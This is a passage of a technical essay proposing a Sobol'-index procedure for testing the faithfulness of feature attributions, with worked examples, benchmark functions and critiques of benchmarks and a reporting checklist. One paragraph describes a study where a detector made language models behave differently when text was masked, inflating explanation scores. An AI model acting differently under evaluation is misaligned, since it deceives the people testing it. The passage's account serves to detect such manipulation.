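5. Use each attribution's scores to forecast the outputs for B. Report the squared correlation next to the additive ceiling, which is the most that any list of scores could achieve. To estimate the ceiling, fit a linear regression to A and test it on B.
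6. Report interactions separately. The group's total index minus its closed index is the share due to interactions between the group and other features, and 1 minus the ceiling is the share due to all interactions.
7. Measure how far each masked input is from the training data, and repeat step 5 on the nearest half.
8. Resample the rows to get confidence intervals, and put a random ranking through the same steps for comparison.

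Steps 3 and 4 follow the standard sampling scheme for Sobol' indices, and Kang and colleagues already score attributions on random masks, much as in step 5. Two other parts are inferred from the mathematics: using an attribution to choose the group whose indices the tester then estimates, and reporting the ceiling next to the score. The full procedure is a proposal and has not been tested on a trained network.

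It requires N(G + 2) model runs, where G is the number of different groups. Five attributions tested at three values of k produce at most 15 groups, so N = 1,000 requires up to 17,000 runs for each prediction. Five deletion curves over 49 image patches need only about 250. With N = 200, the maximum falls to 3,400 runs, but the standard error of a closed index close to 0 rises from about 0.03 to about 0.07. That is precise enough to detect large differences between groups, but not to rank methods that are nearly tied.

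The number of runs depends on how many groups the tester compares, not on how many features the model has. Only the regression in step 5 needs more masks than features. With 121 patches and 1,000 masks, it overestimates the unexplained variance by about 14 per cent, so a true ceiling of 0.80 would be estimated as roughly 0.77. The regression is impractical for single pixels, so the tester has to group them.

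Kang and colleagues' method could replace parts of steps 4 and 6. It approximates the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each important group of features. With fair-coin masks, the squared coefficient of each term is the variance that belongs to that group, so a single fitted function gives the closed index of every group, though the accuracy of these indices depends on the fit.

The choice in step 2 affects every later number. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* proposes a rule for analysts who cannot settle on one distribution. An input is robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index across the candidate distributions exceeds every other input's highest. A tester could apply the same rule to groups of features under several reference values, but it may be too strict. Suppose one group has closed indices of 0.5 and 0.8 under two references, and another has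 0.4 and 0.7. The first group has the higher index under both references but fails the rule, because its lowest index (0.5) is below the second group's highest (0.7). Comparing the groups separately under each reference avoids this problem.

Another option is to draw the reference at random from real records and treat it as another input, with its own column in A and B. Its total index then measures how much of the output's variance depends on the reference, including its interactions with the mask. If that share is large, averaging over references hides differences between them that readers should know about.

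Step 7 matters because a model may treat masked inputs differently from real ones, and a developer can arrange this deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector to language models so that they can respond differently when a tester has removed part of a text. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2 on intact texts. The random scores on the modified model thus far exceeded LIME's comprehensiveness on the unmodified model, which was only 0.16.

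Broader sampling would not prevent this, since a detector could learn to recognize random masks too. A large gap between results for all masks and for the nearest half would be a warning sign, but not proof of manipulation, because ordinary extrapolation can produce the same gap. Conditional sampling or retraining would reduce the gap, but both change what the metric measures.

### Two rankings of three inputs

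The function X1 + 3 · X2 · X3 shows why step 1 has to come first. Let each input again be uniform between −1 and 1, and compare a ranking led by X1 with one led by X2 and X3:

| Test | Index used | X1, X2, X3 | X2, X3, X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one input | Closed | 0.25 | 0 |
| Keep two inputs | Closed | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Remove one input | Total | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Remove two inputs | Total | 1 | 0.75 |

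The ranking that puts X1 first does better if the user keeps one input, because neither X2 nor X3 is informative alone. The other ranking does better if the user keeps two inputs or removes one. If the user removes two, the ranking that puts X1 first does better again, because it removes X1 and X2 and leaves only X3, which explains nothing alone, while the other ranking leaves X1.

The two "keep" rows average 0.25 for the first ranking and 0.375 for the second, and the two "remove" rows average 0.625 and 0.75. A single summary score would therefore favour the second ranking, although a user who can learn only one input should follow the first. Step 6 shows why. The closed and total indices are equal for the pair X2 and X3, so that pair does not interact with X1. For the pair X1 and X2, the indices differ by 0.75 because X2 interacts with X3, which is outside the pair.

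These figures describe the function over all its inputs. For one prediction, the tester uses masks instead. Suppose all three inputs are 1, the reference is 0, and the masks are fair coins. The output variance is 31/16, and the ranking led by X2 now wins every row:

| Test | X1, X2, X3 | X2, X3, X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one input | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Keep two inputs | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Remove one input | 0.13 | 0.58 |
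| Remove two inputs | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Knowing X2 alone is useful here because X3 is never negative, so a positive X2 can only raise the output. If the reference is −1 instead, each input is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the earlier pattern returns. Keeping X1 then explains 0.1 of the variance, and keeping X2 explains none of it.

With the zero reference, the Shapley values are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and the occlusion scores are 1, 3 and 3. Both attributions rank X2 and X3 above X1, so their group indices are the same, but their forecasts differ in accuracy. The squared correlation is 0.71 for the Shapley values and 0.68 for occlusion. An attribution based on adding each input alone to the reference gives 1, 0 and 0, and scores 0.13. The Shapley values reach the additive ceiling, which is 0.71 because the remaining 0.29 comes from the interaction between X2 and X3. A reader who didn't know the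 ceiling might think 0.71 was mediocre.

### Functions with known answers

Before relying on a metric, a tester should check that it gives the right results where the truth is known. Sensitivity analysts have standard functions for this. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) gives formulas for two of them. The Ishigami function has three inputs, each uniform between −π and π:

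f = sin(X1) + 7 · sin²(X2) + 0.1 · X3⁴ · sin(X1)

*Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) lists the function's first-order indices as 0.3139 for X1, 0.4424 for X2 and 0 for X3. The only interaction, between X1 and X3, accounts for 0.244 of the variance, which brings the total indices to 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24. A correct implementation of the metric should rank X2 first when the user keeps one input and X1 first when the user removes one. It should also show that X3 explains nothing by itself but accounts for about a quarter of the variance through its interaction with X1.

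The other function, Sobol's g-function, is a product with one factor for each input:

f = product over i of (|4 · X_i − 2| + c_i) / (1 + c_i)

The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a larger constant c_i makes input i less important. The constants also control the strength of the interactions. With all constants at 0, the formula for the indices implies that the first-order indices add up to 0.86 for two inputs and 0.20 for ten. A tester can check whether step 5 gives the right ceiling both when the model is nearly additive and when it is far from it. Because the inputs are continuous, the regression has to allow each one a curved effect.

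*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) still uses these two functions as its main benchmarks, because the first combines strong non-linearity with interactions and in the second, importance falls rapidly from one input to the next. All the models it trained on data gave estimates near 0 where the true first-order index is 0, but random forests somewhat overestimated the indices of the most influential inputs in some settings.

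An estimator that works on two formulas may fail on others. Puy and colleagues object that each standard function represents only one kind of behaviour, often with few inputs. Their benchmark generates random functions by combining ten basic shapes (such as linear, periodic and discontinuous) and adding interactions among pairs and triples of inputs. This makes it harder to tune an estimator to the test. Tests on any of these functions can show whether the software calculates the indices correctly, but not whether the indices are the right way to judge an explanation of a neural network.

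Several benchmarks come closer to that question. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the labels in the data from the features that influence the model. Designing the data establishes only which features determine the labels. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and, because its networks are about 99 per cent accurate, assumes that they rely on the shapes.

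High accuracy is weak evidence for that assumption. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that marked the central objects would have matched the designed answer even though the network did not use them.

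Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and reports which colour is most common, so they know exactly which pixels matter. They also built a version that behaves unpredictably when it sees a colour outside its design, to imitate a trained network's response to unfamiliar inputs. They ranked attribution methods by how well each marked the pixels that truly support the answer, and correlated this ranking with those from three faithfulness tests:

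| Test | Unpredictable on new colours | Predictable on new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-n, which uses random subsets, came closest to the true ranking in both versions. This is modest evidence for sampling masks broadly. A rank correlation over ten methods has a standard error of about a third, so some of these differences could be chance. The true ranking is also based on whether a method marks the right pixels, while the tests also measure other things, such as the relative size of the scores. That difference may explain part of the disagreement on the predictable network.

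*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) likewise pairs synthetic data with hand-built networks that each isolate one behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, a value of zero is meaningful, like a heart rate of zero, but a method that uses zero as its reference will score it as unimportant. Lee and colleagues also used the collection to find an implementation discrepancy in a popular software library, the kind of error such tests are best at finding.

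If features interact, however, knowing the network does not fully determine the correct scores, because someone still has to decide how to split a joint effect among the features involved. The closed and total indices of a group do not require that decision, so once the tester has fixed the input distribution, they are a less arbitrary known answer to test against.

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that success may not transfer to trained networks. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) warns that results from its deliberately structured tasks may differ on real data, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They use their benchmark only to rule methods out, because one failure is enough to show that a method is not reliable on every model of that class, whereas a method that passes could still fail on other models.

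Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test with a black reference but passed when the reference was the images' actual background colour, a very dark grey. The choice of reference caused the failure, so it is not a reason to abandon the method.

Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which the tester adds a shortcut to the training texts, such as a word that gives away the label, trains an ordinary model, and verifies that the model relies on the shortcut. A good attribution should then rank that word near the top. The model is a real trained network, but the tester knows only one of the things it learned.

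*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested over thirty metrics on ten systems with agreed explanations and on altered versions in which the explanation was wrong. One variance-based metric checked whether the explanation and the system had the same Sobol' indices. Neither it nor any other non-causal metric reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Matching indices can mislead because f and −f have identical indices but opposite outputs.

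Only Méloux and colleagues' own metric passed every test in the benchmark, which they also designed. It makes corresponding changes to the system and the explanation and compares the results. It also changes the parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect. Their explanations are small causal models rather than lists of scores, but both ideas apply to attributions. Step 5 compares forecasts with outputs, so it would reveal a reversed sign if the tester reports the correlation before squaring it. Step 4 can test the features an attribution marks as unimportant, because their total index should be close to 0.

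### When variance is a poor summary

Variance gives large deviations extra weight because it squares them. According to the *sensobol* documentation, variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output distribution is highly skewed or has several peaks. A classifier run on masked inputs can easily produce such a distribution, with a probability near 0 for most masks and near 1 for a few.

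Suppose an output is the sum of two independent parts. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second is 100 once in a thousand cases and otherwise 0. The second part accounts for about 98 per cent of the variance, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 the output depends only on the first. Variance is therefore the wrong measure of importance for explaining an ordinary prediction, though someone designing a flood barrier should care about the rare part.

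*Moment-independent* measures compare whole distributions instead of variances. The best known is Borgonovo's delta. The analyst compares the distribution of the output before and after learning an input's value, takes half the area between the two curves, and averages this over the input's possible values. Delta is 0 if the input and the output are independent, and it cannot exceed 1. In the example above, it is 0.5 for the common part and 0.002 for the rare one. Borgonovo and colleagues also extend the Shapley approach to value functions based on the output's whole distribution.

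Delta can also detect an input that the first-order index misses. If the output is X2 · X3 and each input is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the first-order index of X2 is 0, because knowing X2 never changes the average output. But knowing X2 does change the output's distribution. For example, if X2 is 0, the output must be 0. Delta measures such changes, and its value for X2 is 0.30.

Delta can still miss interactions. In the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, knowing one feature doesn't change the distribution of the output, so delta is 0 for each, and the tester still has to examine the pair. Estimates of delta are also biased upwards in small samples, because delta adds up absolute differences between curves, so the noise in them never cancels. Adding a dummy input that the model never uses would show roughly how large this bias is.

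The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is another measure of dependence. It compares pairs of masked images using a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two things are. If masks that treat a patch the same way also tend to produce similar outputs, the patch and the output are dependent. With suitable kernels, HSIC is 0 only if the patch and the output are independent.

*Making Sense of Dependence* uses HSIC as an attribution method for images. It reports that the method was up to eight times faster than the best earlier methods that need only the model's outputs, with similar faithfulness scores. The method uses the same sample of masks to score all patches, whereas Fel and colleagues' method needs a separate set of hybrid masks for each. A special kernel lets the analyst separate the importance of single patches from that of pairs, much as the functional ANOVA does.

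For a faithfulness metric, however, the variance indices are easier to interpret than HSIC, whose values depend on the kernels and how they are scaled. A total index of 0.3 is simply a share of the variance, and the variance indices have a known additive ceiling. A sensible compromise is to report delta or HSIC as well if a plot of the outputs from step 3 shows strong skew or separate clusters. Both can use the outputs for A and B, so they require no more model runs.

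### The reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey address part of the problem with a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature attribution. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the reference. The next four cover the method, including how it fills in absent features, how it samples, which mathematical properties it has, and how accurate the approximation is. Under the last three, which cover the evidence, a study should check that the attribution changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomized, report at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and name the known failures that may apply.

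These items would resolve many apparent disagreements, because a reader could see that two studies used different references, or that one explained a probability and the other a logit. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not a ratified standard, and say that it does not restrict which methods researchers may use.

The checklist specifies the attribution much more thoroughly than it specifies the test. It requires only one faithfulness metric, so a researcher can try several and report the most favourable. This matters because the common metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite order. The checklist also does not require researchers to report the additive ceiling or a confidence interval for the faithfulness score.

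One of the examples of compliance illustrates the gap. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise for Shapley values from a credit-risk model, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11 in the probability of default. Whether that is good depends on how much the noise changes the output. If the noise typically changes the probability by 0.05, an all-zero attribution would do better, with an infidelity of 0.0025. Infidelity also treats the scores as slopes, and the example does not mention converting the Shapley values to slopes.

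The other example reports an area of 0.74 under an insertion curve, but not the area for a random order or the reference used in the test. Sarpong and Commey offer both as examples of compliance, but the first reports no stability metric. Readers can't judge from either faithfulness score whether the attribution is faithful. A stricter ninth item would require researchers to choose the question and the test before seeing the scores, declare the test's masks and reference values, and report both the result for a random attribution and the best result any attribution could achieve.
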